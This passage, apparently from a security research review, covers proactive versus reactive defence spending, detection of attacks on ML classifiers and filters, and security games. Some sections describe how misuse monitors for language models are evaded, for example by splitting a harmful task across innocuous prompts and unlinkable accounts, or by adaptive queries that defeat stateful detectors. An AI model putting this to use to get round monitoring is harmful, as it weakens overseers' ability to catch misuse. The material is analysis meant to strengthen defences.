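Barth and colleagues' defender spends nothing until the first attack, which is an extreme policy. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) examines how much defence to build in advance when more can be added later. In its model, a defender protects one asset against 25 possible routes of attack. The defender knows the cost of blocking each route but can only estimate what using it would cost the attacker. The attacker knows the true costs and uses the cheapest open route, provided it is profitable. After an attack, the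 defender can block that route, and the attacker looks for the next cheapest one.

In the worked example, the asset is worth $1 million and earns 5% a round, and each successful attack takes $25,000. The cheapest attack is expected to cost the attacker $15,000, and each next-cheapest attack $1,000 more. The table compares a defender who must choose all defences at the start with one who can add to them after attacks. "Return" is the net benefit of security spending as a percentage of that spending, and higher uncertainty means true attack costs vary more widely around the estimates.

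| Uncertainty | Single plan: defences | Single plan: rounds with an attack | Single plan: return | Staged: defences at the start | Staged: rounds with an attack | Staged: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 51.5% | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | None | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | None | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

With no uncertainty, waiting has no value, and a defender who can react blocks the same 11 threats as one who gets only one chance. With a little uncertainty, the defender who can react starts with 9 defences instead of 12. Attacks become about two and a half times as frequent, but the money goes to weaknesses that attackers use, and the return rises from 31.2% to 52.8%. With a lot of uncertainty, a defender who gets only one chance gives up, because no affordable set of defences is likely to include the right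 ones. In that case, being able to react makes defending worthwhile and so prevents most attacks.

Even the most uncertain of these staged defenders builds three defences before the first attack. The best policy in this model therefore combines planning and reacting whenever there is any uncertainty, with less planning as the planner's estimates get worse.

British banks went through several rounds of this game. When they replaced signatures with PINs for card payments, fraud in shops fell as expected, but fraudsters switched more quickly than the banks had foreseen to using cloned cards at foreign cash machines and making purchases where nobody checks the card in person. Many banks later responded with PIN readers for online transactions.

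Two features of the example favour waiting. First, an attack takes only 2.5% of the asset's value, so attacks in 6.1% of rounds cost about $1,500 a round on average. If each attack destroyed the whole asset, the same frequency would cost $61,000 a round, more than the $50,000 the asset earns. Second, the calculation covers only the defender's own costs. When a shop loses its customers' card numbers, the customers bear part of the harm, and Böhme and Moore accept that public policy may need to correct for this.

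They also found that building more in advance can be better when defences have large upfront costs, at least if uncertainty is moderate. Planning can also reduce uncertainty. *The Days Before Zero Day (2016)* extends the model to security engineering before release, which helps the defender learn more about the software's vulnerabilities and raises the attacker's costs. In Böhme and Moore's table, attacks fall from 15.7% of rounds to 6.1% when a staged defender cuts uncertainty from 4 to 1. Such research can therefore pay for itself even if it doesn't fix any particular vulnerability.

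### Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals are one of the few places where the two approaches can be compared in practice, because US law makes them disclose large breaches and detailed records of their security purchases exist. Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, classed an investment as proactive if an organisation made it before a breach and reactive if it made it in response to one. The study covered 2,386 hospitals over five years, according to Johnson's account in Owen Graduate School of Management's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*. The data ran from 2005 to 2009, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, a course summary of the study.

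The researchers used a hazard model, which estimates how each factor changes the rate at which breaches occur. They found that proactive investment was associated with fewer breaches than reactive investment and was more cost-effective. To check this result, they repeated the analysis with security tools valued in dollars, using 3,982 observations. Each extra unit of proactive spending was associated with a breach rate about 4% lower. For reactive spending, the difference was about 0.2%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

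The dollar analysis estimates coefficients of −0.041 for proactive spending and 0.002 for reactive spending, with standard errors of 0.017 and 0.018. If the estimates are independent, they differ by about 1.7 standard errors, slightly short of the usual threshold of 2. The analysis gives good evidence that proactive spending goes with fewer breaches, but weaker evidence that it beats reactive spending.

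The association also doesn't prove that the spending prevented the breaches. Well-run hospitals may invest early and have fewer breaches for other reasons. Reactive spenders have, by definition, already had a breach, so they may have been more attractive or weaker targets to begin with. Kwon and Johnson statistically corrected for self-selection and controlled for factors such as the number of beds, but such corrections can miss differences that nobody recorded. A hospital with better monitoring may also look less secure because it finds breaches that another would miss.

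Legal pressure also seems to matter. In the dollar analysis, the reduction associated with each unit of proactive spending shrank from about 4% to about 1% where security laws applied. Organisations may buy what a rule requires without asking which threats they face, in which case their results are a poor test of careful planning. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) similarly argue that hospitals benefit less from security technology when they adopt it symbolically. *Where is IT in Information Security?*, which followed 260 US-listed companies for eight years, found that spending on security measures alone may not prevent breaches.

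Johnson uses the hospital study to answer those who advise observing attacks before allocating money. He argues that they overlook how much an organisation learns by searching for its own weaknesses. This is a fair criticism of waiting passively, but the study doesn't refute Barth and colleagues' theorem, because hospitals don't meet its conditions. A single hospital may have only one or two serious breaches in five years. With ten edges of surface 1 and two attacks, the theorem allows an average gap of about 2.4 times the budget, so it guarantees nothing. The study also counted any purchase after a breach as reactive, even a panicked one, whereas the theorem's algorithm shifts money gradually and in proportion to a long record of attacks.

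Reacting can cause harm that neither model includes. Hospitals often respond to a breach with stricter logins and automatic time-outs, which also slow down doctors and nurses. Research co-authored by Johnson and described in Vanderbilt University's *Data breach fixes could impact patient care* (2019) suggests that such measures may delay life-saving treatment. A measure introduced before a breach could slow staff down too, but the hospital would have more time to test it on a ward first.

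Despite the case for planning, health care organisations still took a mainly reactive approach in a benchmarking study that Alder (2025) reports in *Healthcare Organizations Struggling to Shift from Reactive to Proactive Cybersecurity*.

### Dividing effort between prevention and response

For a single weakness, a simple calculation helps to show when to fix it in advance. Let C be the cost of the fix, p the probability that attackers will ever use the weakness, and H the harm they would do before the defender had a working fix. Fixing it now costs C. Waiting costs p × (H + C) on average, assuming the fix costs the same later. Fixing it now is cheaper when:

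`H > C (1 − p) / p`

If a fix costs $50,000 and the probability of an attack is 10%, prevention pays when the expected harm from an attack exceeds $450,000. At a probability of 50%, the threshold drops to $50,000. In Böhme and Moore's model, uncertainty favours waiting because a defender who can't tell which of many weaknesses attackers will use has to assign a low probability to each.

Severity, reversibility and frequency all affect H. Suppose fraudsters place 20 false orders a day with an online shop, the response delay is ten days, and the shop loses $100 per order after recovering what it can. H is then $20,000, so at a probability of 10% the shop should wait and keep its staff ready to respond. A theft of a hospital's patient records might happen only once, but nobody can make the records private again. If the harm is $2 million, the hospital should fix the weakness now.

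Some preventive spending makes an attack survivable rather than less likely. A tested backup might reduce the harm from a destroyed database from $5 million to $100,000. At a probability of 10%, that moves the remaining weakness from well above the $450,000 threshold to well below it, so the company can react to attacks that it previously had to prevent.

Frequent attacks do more harm for each day of delay, but the defender also learns quickly from them where to spend. When attacks are rare, an organisation may wait years for examples of its own, but it can learn sooner from other organisations' breaches. By Johnson's count, US health care organisations disclosed more than 650 large breaches in about four years, affecting nearly 22 million patients. That is far more breaches than any one hospital would see.

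The formula is a poor guide to losses that would end the organisation. Suppose a company worth $40 million has a 0.1% chance of an attack that would destroy it, and the fix costs $50,000. The loss is below the threshold of just under $50 million, so by the formula the company should wait. Many owners would still pay for the fix, for the same reason that people pay more for home insurance than their average loss.

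A company can combine both approaches by dividing its budget according to what it could survive. With 100 units to spend, it might commit 40 permanently to backups and to defending the routes that lead to irreversible harm, and reallocate the other 60 in response to attacks. Barth and colleagues' guarantee would then apply to the 60 units, compared with the best fixed division of those units over the remaining edges. The company would still have to spend some of the 60 before the first attack, on monitoring tools to see which edges attackers use and, as Barth and colleagues recommend, on a way to test and release patches quickly.

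## How are attacks detected, and how does the design of a defence help or hinder detection?

A defender can learn only from attacks that it detects, and a filter's own decisions don't reveal its mistakes. If an email filter could tell which accepted messages were spam, it would have blocked them. Evidence of missed attacks has to come from decoys, changes in the traffic, a second classifier, patterns across many requests, or people who see the results. Each source misses some attacks. Malicious requests are also usually rare, so even an accurate detector can raise far more false alarms than true ones. Some defence designs also leave more evidence of an attack than others. Sethi and colleagues argue that a stricter filter can make a successful attack harder to detect and repair.

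### Evidence from people and decoys

Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 academic and industry works in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* and noted that the correct answers are often unavailable while a system is in use. User reports supply some of them. Someone who finds a pill advertisement in their inbox knows the spam filter made a mistake and can report it within minutes. But victims can only report harm they notice, so malware that quietly copies files may never be reported. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and has no reason to report it.

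Reviewing outputs later can fill part of this gap. A bank learns that it approved a fraudulent payment when the cardholder disputes it, perhaps weeks later. A company that runs a language model can search saved answers for dangerous instructions. This can work even when the attacker has disguised the request, because the answer still has to be useful to him. Reviewers have more time and information than a filter that must decide instantly, but waiting for them delays the response. They also miss harm that arises only from several outputs combined.

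Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses. A good report explains how an attack works and may arrive before any criminal has tried it. But it doesn't show whether anyone is already using the weakness, and it reveals little about what real attackers want, because bounty hunters look for whatever the company pays for.

A decoy, or honeypot, is a fake target that legitimate users have no reason to contact, such as an email address that belongs to nobody. Almost any message sent to it is suspicious, so false alarms are rare. Sethi and colleagues cite Lee, Caverlee and Webb (2010), who collected information about spammers by placing human-like automated profiles on MySpace and Twitter. Decoys work best against attackers who try many targets, because a thief who has already chosen one hospital's database will probably never touch a decoy elsewhere.

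### Drift and disagreement

Drift is a change over time in the data a system handles. Naveed and colleagues distinguish three kinds. In data drift, the inputs change, for example because more emails contain pictures. In label drift, the system's predictions shift, for example when a filter that blocked 30% of mail now blocks 40%. In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and correct answers changes, for example when the word "invoice" used to suggest ordinary mail but now suggests fraud. An email provider can measure data drift and label drift without knowing which messages are spam, so it can use them as rough substitutes for accuracy.

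Measures of drift can reveal a large, sudden campaign, but they can't show whether an attack caused the change, since a holiday sale also changes the mail. They are poor at detecting small or slow attacks. In *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) simulated an attacker who probed a filter with test messages that made up 5% of the traffic. The filter's accuracy hardly changed until the main attack began.

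Another method compares the outputs of several classifiers trained on different features. The classifiers usually agree about ordinary inputs, but an attack that changes only some features may fool only some of them. According to Sethi and colleagues, Smutz and Stavrou (2016) used a sudden rise in disagreement to detect disguised malicious PDFs without needing labelled files. The method fails if an attacker imitates the features of legitimate inputs thoroughly enough to fool all the classifiers. When Sethi and Kantardzic tested a detector of this general kind against such an attacker, it missed the attack on all four datasets.

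### Suspicious sequences of queries

An attacker who searches for a weakness by trial and error usually sends many similar inputs. Each may look harmless, but the sequence can reveal the attack. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) built a detector that keeps a history of each account's queries to an image classifier. It flags the account whenever a new image is too close, on average, to the 50 most similar earlier ones. The researchers set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of ordinary images.

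They tested two standard attacks on small photographs. Both always succeeded eventually, but one needed about 14,700 queries and triggered 288 detections, while the other needed about 325,000 and triggered 6,377. That is about one detection every 51 queries, almost as often as the design allows, since it needs 50 earlier images for comparison. The service closes an account after each detection, so the defence works by raising the attacker's costs. If a new account costs $2, one successful image costs $576 with the first attack and about $12,800 with the second.

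Chen and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector by disguising the queries. Attacks that used simple image changes still triggered at least a hundred detections on average, and they concluded that the detector was hard to evade. Like other defences that monitor queries, the detector misses attacks prepared on a substitute model.

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) later found that adaptive attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time against each of four defences of this type. Before the attacks were adapted, their success rate against the best defence was close to zero. The four included Chen and colleagues' detector and the newer Blacklight, which had stopped every attack in earlier tests. Blacklight compares queries across all accounts, so opening new ones doesn't help the attacker. Several modified versions of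 the defences did little better.

The attacks worked because these defences react visibly. Each rejected query or closed account gives the attacker information about which inputs the detector treats as similar. Chen and colleagues had suggested waiting for a random number of further queries before closing an account, which makes the reaction less informative. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues' defence reveals even less, because it returns a misleading label instead of rejecting the query.

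Similar queries can also be innocent. For example, a security camera may send thousands of nearly identical frames to a classifier. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) therefore adds a second check, which tests whether the classifier's successive confidence scores depend on one another, as they tend to when an attacker bases each query on the previous answer. The system found all the attacks and wrongly flagged at most 6% of innocent query sequences, against 42% for another recent detector. Lee and colleagues report that it also withstands Feng and colleagues' adaptive attack, but they ran that test themselves, and an attacker who concentrates on the second check might do better. A 6% rate is also still high, because a service with 10,000 innocent sequences a day would wrongly flag up to 600 of them.

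The queries in an attack on a language model needn't resemble each other. An attacker can split a harmful task into questions that each seem acceptable, then combine the answers. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that detectors that check one prompt at a time miss such attacks. Its new detectors, which check a user's whole stream of requests, showed promise.

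### The base-rate problem

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of malicious requests and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detector then raises 99 true alarms a day and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 1% of alarms are true. Legitimate requests outnumber malicious ones by 100,000 to one, so even a 0.1% false positive rate produces far more false alarms than true ones.

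A second review stage can reduce the alarms to a manageable number. Suppose it examines only the flagged requests and keeps 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. The table is based on staff spending five minutes on each remaining alarm.

| Method | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are true | Staff time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 99 | 10,000 | 1% | 842 hours |
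| With a second stage that uses different evidence | 94 | 100 | 48% | 16 hours |
| With a second stage that repeats many of the first one's mistakes | 94 | 3,000 | 3% | 258 hours |

The second stage discards five true alarms but reduces the work from about 105 full-time reviewers to two. It needs different evidence from the first stage. If both stages flag messages because they mention chemicals, a chemistry teacher wrongly flagged by the first will probably be flagged by the second too. In the last row, 3,000 false alarms remain because the second stage is assumed to wrongly keep 30% of the first stage's false alarms instead of 1%. A check of the account's age or payment history would be more likely to clear the teacher.

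The share of true alarms also depends on the size of the attack. If 100,000 of the 10 million requests were malicious, the first detector alone would raise 99,000 true alarms and 9,900 false ones, so 91% of its alarms would be true. A detector that works well against a spam flood can therefore be nearly useless against a small, targeted attack.

Grouping alarms by account helps if attackers reuse their accounts. Suppose that in a day, a million legitimate users send ten requests each, and an attacker sends 100 requests from ten accounts. If the service investigates only accounts with three or more alarms that day, it will almost certainly investigate all ten of the attacker's accounts. If false alarms fell at random, it would also investigate an innocent user about once every eight days. The real rate would be higher because some legitimate users trigger false alarms repeatedly, such as a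 chemistry teacher whose questions may raise alarms every day.

If the attacker sends each request from a new account, no account has more than one malicious request and the method finds nothing. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who split up a harmful task in this way. They tested ten policies for deciding which requests to refuse, with limits on wrongful refusals that included a cap of 0.5% on unrelated traffic. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded the limits. Useful detection was possible when the service could recognise requests that belonged together. They conclude that an effective defence needs something more, such as reliably linking identities, making new ones harder or more expensive to create, or controlling how people use the answers.

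### Why a stricter filter can leave less evidence

Sethi and colleagues illustrate their argument with two features, each either 0 or 1. For an email filter, the first might be whether the sender's web domain is over a year old, and the second whether the message addresses the recipient by name. Legitimate messages are (1,1), and malicious ones are (0,0) until the attacker starts changing them.

A lenient filter accepts a message if either feature is 1. The attacker can get past it in three ways, and the designers can block two of them by retraining.

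| Attack that gets through | Possible repair |
|---|---|
| (1,0) | Require the second feature |
| (0,1) | Require the first feature |
| (1,1) | None with these two features |

A strict filter accepts only messages with both features, so the attacker has to send (1,1). This attack is harder to find, but once he finds it, the filter can't distinguish his messages from legitimate ones. Retraining doesn't help, and a monitor that uses the same two features has nothing unusual to detect. The designers must find new features and collect new data, which takes time and money.

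If an attacker in the example tries the four combinations at random, a quarter of his attempts will be the unrepairable (1,1) whichever filter is in place, so the example doesn't show that strict filters cause more unrepairable attacks per attempt. The strict filter also blocks (1,0) and (0,1). Sethi and colleagues' argument depends on the attacker trying until an attack gets through. He will then find a repairable attack first two times out of three against the lenient filter, but will always end up with the unrepairable one against the strict filter. Strictness therefore helps against attackers who give up early but may backfire against persistent ones. With ten features instead of two, a random search would take about a thousand attempts on average to pass the strict filter, and those attempts could get him detected.

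Whether a strict filter is better than a lenient one depends on how it changes the attacker's search time and the response delay. Suppose both are 10 days with the lenient filter, so spam gets through half the time, and the strict filter increases the search time to 100 days. If finding new features lengthens the response delay to 50 days, spam gets through a third of the time, and the strict filter is better. If it lengthens the delay to 200 days, spam gets through two thirds of the time, and the lenient filter is better.

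Sethi and colleagues tested the two approaches against a simulated attacker who could see only whether the filter accepted an input. The strict filter learned what legitimate inputs look like and blocked everything else, while the lenient one learned a boundary between legitimate and malicious inputs. They used two artificial datasets and a third containing mouse movements that distinguish people from bots. In the table, "looks legitimate" is the share of attack inputs that a separate model of legitimate traffic accepted. "Disagreement" is the share of successful attacks on which a group of classifiers trained on different features strongly disagreed, so a higher figure means attacks are easier to detect.

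| Data | Filter | Attack success rate | Looks legitimate | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 2 features | Strict | 56% | 67% | 0% |
| Artificial, 2 features | Lenient | 89% | 0% | 85% |
| Artificial, 10 features | Strict | 4% | 67% | 0% |
| Artificial, 10 features | Lenient | 99% | 10% | 28% |
| Mouse movements | Strict | 88% | 23% | 0% |
| Mouse movements | Lenient | 99% | 1% | 14% |

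The mouse data support the argument best, because there the strict filter prevented few attacks and the successful ones no longer caused any disagreement. With ten artificial features, however, the strict filter cut the attack success rate from 99% to 4%, and many defenders would gladly accept poorer evidence for that reduction. The "looks legitimate" column is also somewhat biased towards the lenient filter, because the model used to produce it is itself a strict filter, and attacks designed to pass one strict filter are more likely to pass another.

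The simulated attacker also had more freedom than most real ones. It could choose the feature values, and any accepted input counted as a success, whether or not it would still have worked as an attack. A real phishing page, for example, has to ask for a password. If a strict filter checks features that attackers can't imitate without spoiling the attack, it can block them without leading them to make attacks that look exactly like legitimate inputs.

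### Holding some features back

A lenient filter gives only limited protection against a patient attacker. Sethi and Kantardzic point out that the attacker can probe the filter that accepts either feature, discover that both matter, and then send (1,1). If the filter uses only the first feature, it accepts both (1,0) and (1,1), so the attacker can't learn from probing that the second feature matters.

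Sethi and colleagues propose leaving some informative features out of the filter and using them to detect attacks and repair the filter. They tested this on five datasets, including phishing websites and handwritten digits, by hiding a random half of the features. Their attacker used only attacks that seemed to imitate legitimate inputs in many ways at once. About 99% of attacks succeeded whether or not features were hidden. But hiding features raised the share of successful attacks that caused strong disagreement from 19% to 56% on the phishing data and from 0.2% to 7.5% on the mouse data. A model trained only on the hidden features would have accepted between 32% and 67% of the attacks, so it gives designers a partial basis for repairing the filter.

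The filter also loses information it could have used. Accuracy on the phishing data fell from 93.1% to 89.4% before any attack began. Accuracy did not fall on two of the other datasets, presumably because the remaining features contained enough of the same information.

Sethi and Kantardzic built a working monitor from this idea. One classifier makes the decisions, while a second, trained on the hidden features, runs alongside it without affecting them. If the two begin to disagree unusually often, people are asked to label a batch of recent inputs. If the labels confirm an attack, the system retrains both classifiers. The table gives the accuracy on four simulated streams of 20,000 inputs, with an attack starting halfway through.

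| Monitoring method | Accuracy over the stream | Share of inputs labelled | Attack detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69–74% | 0% | Never |
| Disagreement, with no hidden features | 69–74% | 0% | Never |
| Hidden classifier | 91–97% | 2.5% | Always |
| Correct label for every input | 94–98% | 100% | Always |

These figures are for a version that divides the features again after each attack. This tends to improve accuracy, but it moves some hidden features into the visible filter, where an attacker can study them. Using the same division throughout keeps the hidden features secret but lowers accuracy by about two percentage points over five successive attacks. Hiding only a tenth of the features gave similar accuracy but caused more false alarms on two of the datasets. Sethi and Kantardzic recommend hiding between a quarter and a half of the important features.

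Half of the inputs in these streams were malicious, which makes a rise in disagreement easy to see. Suppose that in the service with 10 million requests a day, the two classifiers disagree on 1% of legitimate requests, or about 100,000 a day. That number would typically vary by about 300 from one day to the next by chance. Sethi and Kantardzic's threshold was three times the normal variation, so all 100 malicious requests could cause disagreement without setting off the alarm, which makes the method better suited to large campaigns than to rare, targeted attacks.

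Hiding features also seems to conflict with Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Sethi and colleagues reply that attackers can know which features exist, and that the defence only misleads them about which ones matter. This reply is weak because detection then depends on keeping secret which features matter, and a former employee could reveal that. An attacker might not even need to know, since anyone with an email account has plenty of legitimate messages to imitate in every respect.

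Kerckhoffs's principle allows a secret key if the owner can easily replace it. Google's method of scrambling files with a secret key meets this condition, because Google could change a leaked key and retrain the model. Hidden features are harder to replace, because a filter has a limited number of informative features and its owner can't invent a new one each time one becomes known. They are therefore more defensible as an extra alarm than as the main protection. If the hidden features become known, the defender loses the alarm, but the visible filter should still be good enough to use without it.

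### Designing a defence that leaves evidence

Designers can prepare for detection by adding a check that doesn't affect the filter's decisions. The check could use hidden features or be a slower, more expensive test applied to a random sample. For example, an email provider that can't afford to run every malware scanner on every attachment could run them all on a random 1%. If an attacker sent 500 malicious files and one of the scanners could recognise them, the provider would have a 99% chance of catching at least one. A single file sent to one victim would almost certainly escape, so the provider would still need other ways to find attacks that this check misses.

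People have limited time to label inputs, so a design should direct them to the most informative ones. Sethi and Kantardzic tested this on artificial data in which 10% of inputs were malicious and people could label 10% of a batch. When the system chose inputs at random, 10% of the labelled inputs were malicious. When it devoted up to half of the labels to inputs on which the classifiers disagreed, 43% were malicious. The retrained filter's F-measure, a score that falls when the filter misses attacks or raises false alarms, was 0.86 instead of 0.72. Some labels should still go to inputs on which the classifiers agree, because an attack that thoroughly imitates legitimate traffic would be among them.

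Logs are more useful if they link related requests and record how each decision was made. For each decision, a service could store the input, the account, the version of the filter and the score from each classifier. Without the old scores, investigators who rerun the input through a retrained filter can't tell how close the original decision was. Requiring a verified phone number or a small payment for each new account makes it harder for attackers to spread requests over many accounts. It also burdens honest users and makes them less anonymous, so it is easier to justify for a powerful or dangerous service than for an ordinary one.

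The designers should also decide in advance how visibly the system will react, since an immediate rejection can teach an attacker how to avoid detection. If a request could cause serious harm, the service has to block it at once, even though the attacker learns something from the rejection. In less urgent cases, it can record the alarm and delay its response while it collects more evidence.

The strictness of the filter should depend on how much harm a successful attack would do. A strict filter makes sense for access to patient records, where a theft does irreversible harm. With bulk spam, each message does little harm and the provider sees thousands of examples, so a somewhat more lenient filter with a separate monitor may let through less spam over a year than a strict one.

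## What do attackers' choices of target reveal about their aims?

The target is usually the easiest thing to record about a detected attack. The reactive defender in Barth and colleagues' theorem shifts money towards targets that have been attacked, without considering why attackers chose them. A defender who knew why could also predict where attackers will go when the protection changes or a new target appears. But attackers' choices depend on how well targets are protected as well as on what the attackers want. A burglar may avoid a bank because it is well guarded, even if he wants its money most. Much of the research on separating these two influences comes from work on planning security patrols.

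### Protection that the attacker can observe

A Stackelberg security game is a model in which a defender commits to a pattern of protection, and an attacker then observes it and picks a target. The pattern is usually random, so an attacker who has watched for months knows how often guards visit each target but not where they are tonight. De Nittis and Trovò (2018), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*, describe applications at airports, at ports and on trains, and later ones against poaching and illegal fishing.

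Let x be the probability that guards are protecting a target, R the attacker's reward if they aren't, and P his penalty if they are. An attack on that target is then worth, on average:

`U = xP + (1 − x)R`

Suppose a company has two warehouses and one night guard, and would lose the same amount from a break-in at either warehouse. A thief values the contents of warehouse A at 4 and those of B at 1, and gets nothing if he meets the guard. The guard should spend just under 80% of nights at A. The thief still slightly prefers A, and meets the guard there almost 80% of the time. If the guard spent more than 80% of nights at A, the thief would switch to B, where he would meet the guard less than 20% of the time.

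If the company had the thief's values backwards, he would choose B under the same schedule, and the guard would catch him only about 20% of the time. A company that didn't know his values could split the guard's time evenly and catch him half the time. In this example, knowing his values raises the catch rate to almost 80%.

### Updating beliefs about the type of attacker

A defender can learn an attacker's values by listing the possible types of attacker and seeing which type best explains the attacks. Suppose that under the company's current schedule, type X, who resells phones, attacks A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. Type Y, who sells tools, attacks A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. For each observed attack, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of X against Y by the attack's probability under X divided by its probability under Y. An attack on A therefore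 doubles the odds of X, and an attack on B divides them by three.

If the company starts with equal odds and sees eight attacks on A and two on B, the odds in favour of type X become 2⁸/3², or about 28 to 1, which raises its probability from 50% to about 97%.

That figure depends on the starting belief. If the company had given X only a 5% chance, the same ten attacks would raise it to 60%. The calculation also assumes that the attacks are independent. If all eight attacks on A happened in one week because a gang had found a broken lock, they are closer to one observation than to eight. Counting them as one would leave X at 18%, starting from equal odds. The calculation also assumes that each choice reflects the attacker's real preference, but attackers can feign a preference, and *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* found that defenders who ignore this can lose heavily.

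The true type may also be missing from the list. Suppose the real thief attacks A 60% of the time, and the company sees 600 attacks on A out of 1,000. Bayes' rule then favours type Y by more than a billion to one, although Y would have attacked A only about 400 times. With enough data, the method picks the listed type that fits best, and it can become almost certain of that type even though it is wrong. A small difference in behaviour can also change the result. In the long run, the method would identify a thief who attacks A 61% of the time as Y and one who does so 62% of the time as X.

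The types' probabilities can't reveal this problem, because they only compare the types with each other. The company also has to check whether the most probable type predicts the data. Type Y would produce 400 attacks on A, give or take about 15, so 600 is far outside its range. The company could also add a catch-all type that might attack A with any probability from 0 to 1. If all three types start out equally likely, then after the ten original attacks X has a probability of 75%, the catch-all 23% and Y 3%. After the 1,000 attacks, the catch-all would have almost all the probability, and the company would know that it needs a better list.

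### Attackers who don't always pick the best target

The probabilities 0.8 and 0.4 hold only for the current schedule. To predict what happens when the guard moves, the company needs a rule that connects the attacker's choices to the value of each target. The simplest rule is perfect rationality, which most deployed systems had adopted, according to *Improving Resource Allocation Strategies Against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013). A perfectly rational attacker who faces a fixed schedule keeps attacking his favourite target, so the company can't learn from his choices how he ranks the others.

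Quantal response allows for worse choices. It gives target i this probability of attack:

`q_i = exp(λU_i) / Σ_j exp(λU_j)`

U_i is the expected value of target i to the attacker, the sum runs over all targets, and λ measures how strongly expected value influences his choice. At λ = 0 he chooses at random, and as λ grows he comes closer to always choosing the target with the highest expected value.

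Suppose an attacker chooses A 75% of the time and B 25%, and A is worth 2 more to him. Under the formula, the ratio of the two probabilities is exp(2λ). The observed ratio is 3, so λ = ln(3)/2, or about 0.55. The defender can then predict that the split would be about 63/37 if the difference in value fell to 1, and 90/10 if it rose to 4.

The estimate is rough when there are few attacks. If the split comes from 100 attacks, a 95% confidence interval for λ runs from about 0.3 to 0.8, but with only 12 attacks the interval includes zero, so the attacker might be choosing at random.

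A 75/25 split also fits λ = 1.1 and a difference in value of 1, because the defender can infer only the product of λ and the difference from the attacker's choices. The defender therefore can't tell a careful attacker with a mild preference from a careless one with a strong preference without other evidence of what the targets are worth to the attacker, such as the resale price of stolen goods.

An attacker's occasional worse choices help the defender learn. Perrault, Wilder and colleagues (2019) point out in *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* that an attacker who follows quantal response eventually reveals his relative values for all the targets, even if the defender never changes the schedule.

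### Weighing protection, reward and penalty separately

Standard quantal response assumes that attackers combine probabilities and payoffs correctly before choosing. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, replaced the expected value with a simple weighted sum:

`Û = w₁x + w₂R + w₃P`

In this extension, subjective utility quantal response (SUQR), the attacker can give any weight to protection, reward and penalty. The weighted sum is mathematically odd, because a penalty counts in full even when guards almost never visit the target. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people may use simple rules like this when they choose.

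They tested the idea in an online game with eight targets and three guards, modelled on the terminals of Los Angeles airport. Players saw each target's reward, penalty and probability of being guarded, then chose one to attack. From the choices of 33 people who played ten games, the researchers estimated weights of −9.85 for protection, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty. With these weights, raising a target's protection by ten percentage points cuts the odds of an attack on it, relative to any other target, by about 63%. The reward would have to rise by about 2.7 points, on a scale that goes up to 10, to cancel that effect.

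The researchers then compared the models' predictions with players' choices in 100 other sets of payoffs. In a statistical test, SUQR's predictions did not clearly differ from the choices in 51% of the sets, compared with 8% for standard quantal response. A version of SUQR with two more weights, for the defender's reward and penalty, did slightly worse, at 44%.

A better prediction is useful only if it leads to better protection. Nguyen and colleagues compared schedules planned with SUQR against schedules from MATCH, which does not model how people choose but limits the defender's loss if the attacker picks a target that is not his best. The table shows in how many of the 22 payoff sets each method gave the defender a significantly better result than the other.

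| Players and game | SUQR better | No clear difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The experts were 27 current or former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit. They played somewhat more rationally than the online workers, with an estimated λ of 0.91 against 0.77. If two targets differed by 2 in expected value, the experts would choose the better one about 86% of the time and the online workers about 82%. Even so, in 19 of the 22 payoff sets, schedules planned with SUQR did significantly better against the experts than schedules designed for a perfectly rational attacker, and they never did worse on average.

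The two rows for 24 targets suggest that weights learned in one setting transfer only partly to another. SUQR's advantage grew when the researchers re-estimated the weights from 388 choices in the larger game. An improved version of MATCH, which used the SUQR weights and tuned its caution with the model, came much closer to SUQR, winning three comparisons and losing five. The information learned from people's choices seems to have mattered more than which of the two planning methods used it.

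The researchers chose payoff sets for which the methods produced different schedules, so the difference in the table is probably larger than in a typical case. The players also risked only a small bonus, while a real attacker may risk prison.

De Nittis and Trovò describe another weakness, which appeared in experiments with repeated games. The estimated weight on protection was positive, as if people were attracted to guards, although the players mostly attacked targets with moderate or low protection. To fix this, the researchers developed a model called SHARP, which replaces the stated probability of protection with a curve. The fitted curve implied that people gave too little weight to low and medium probabilities and too much to high ones.

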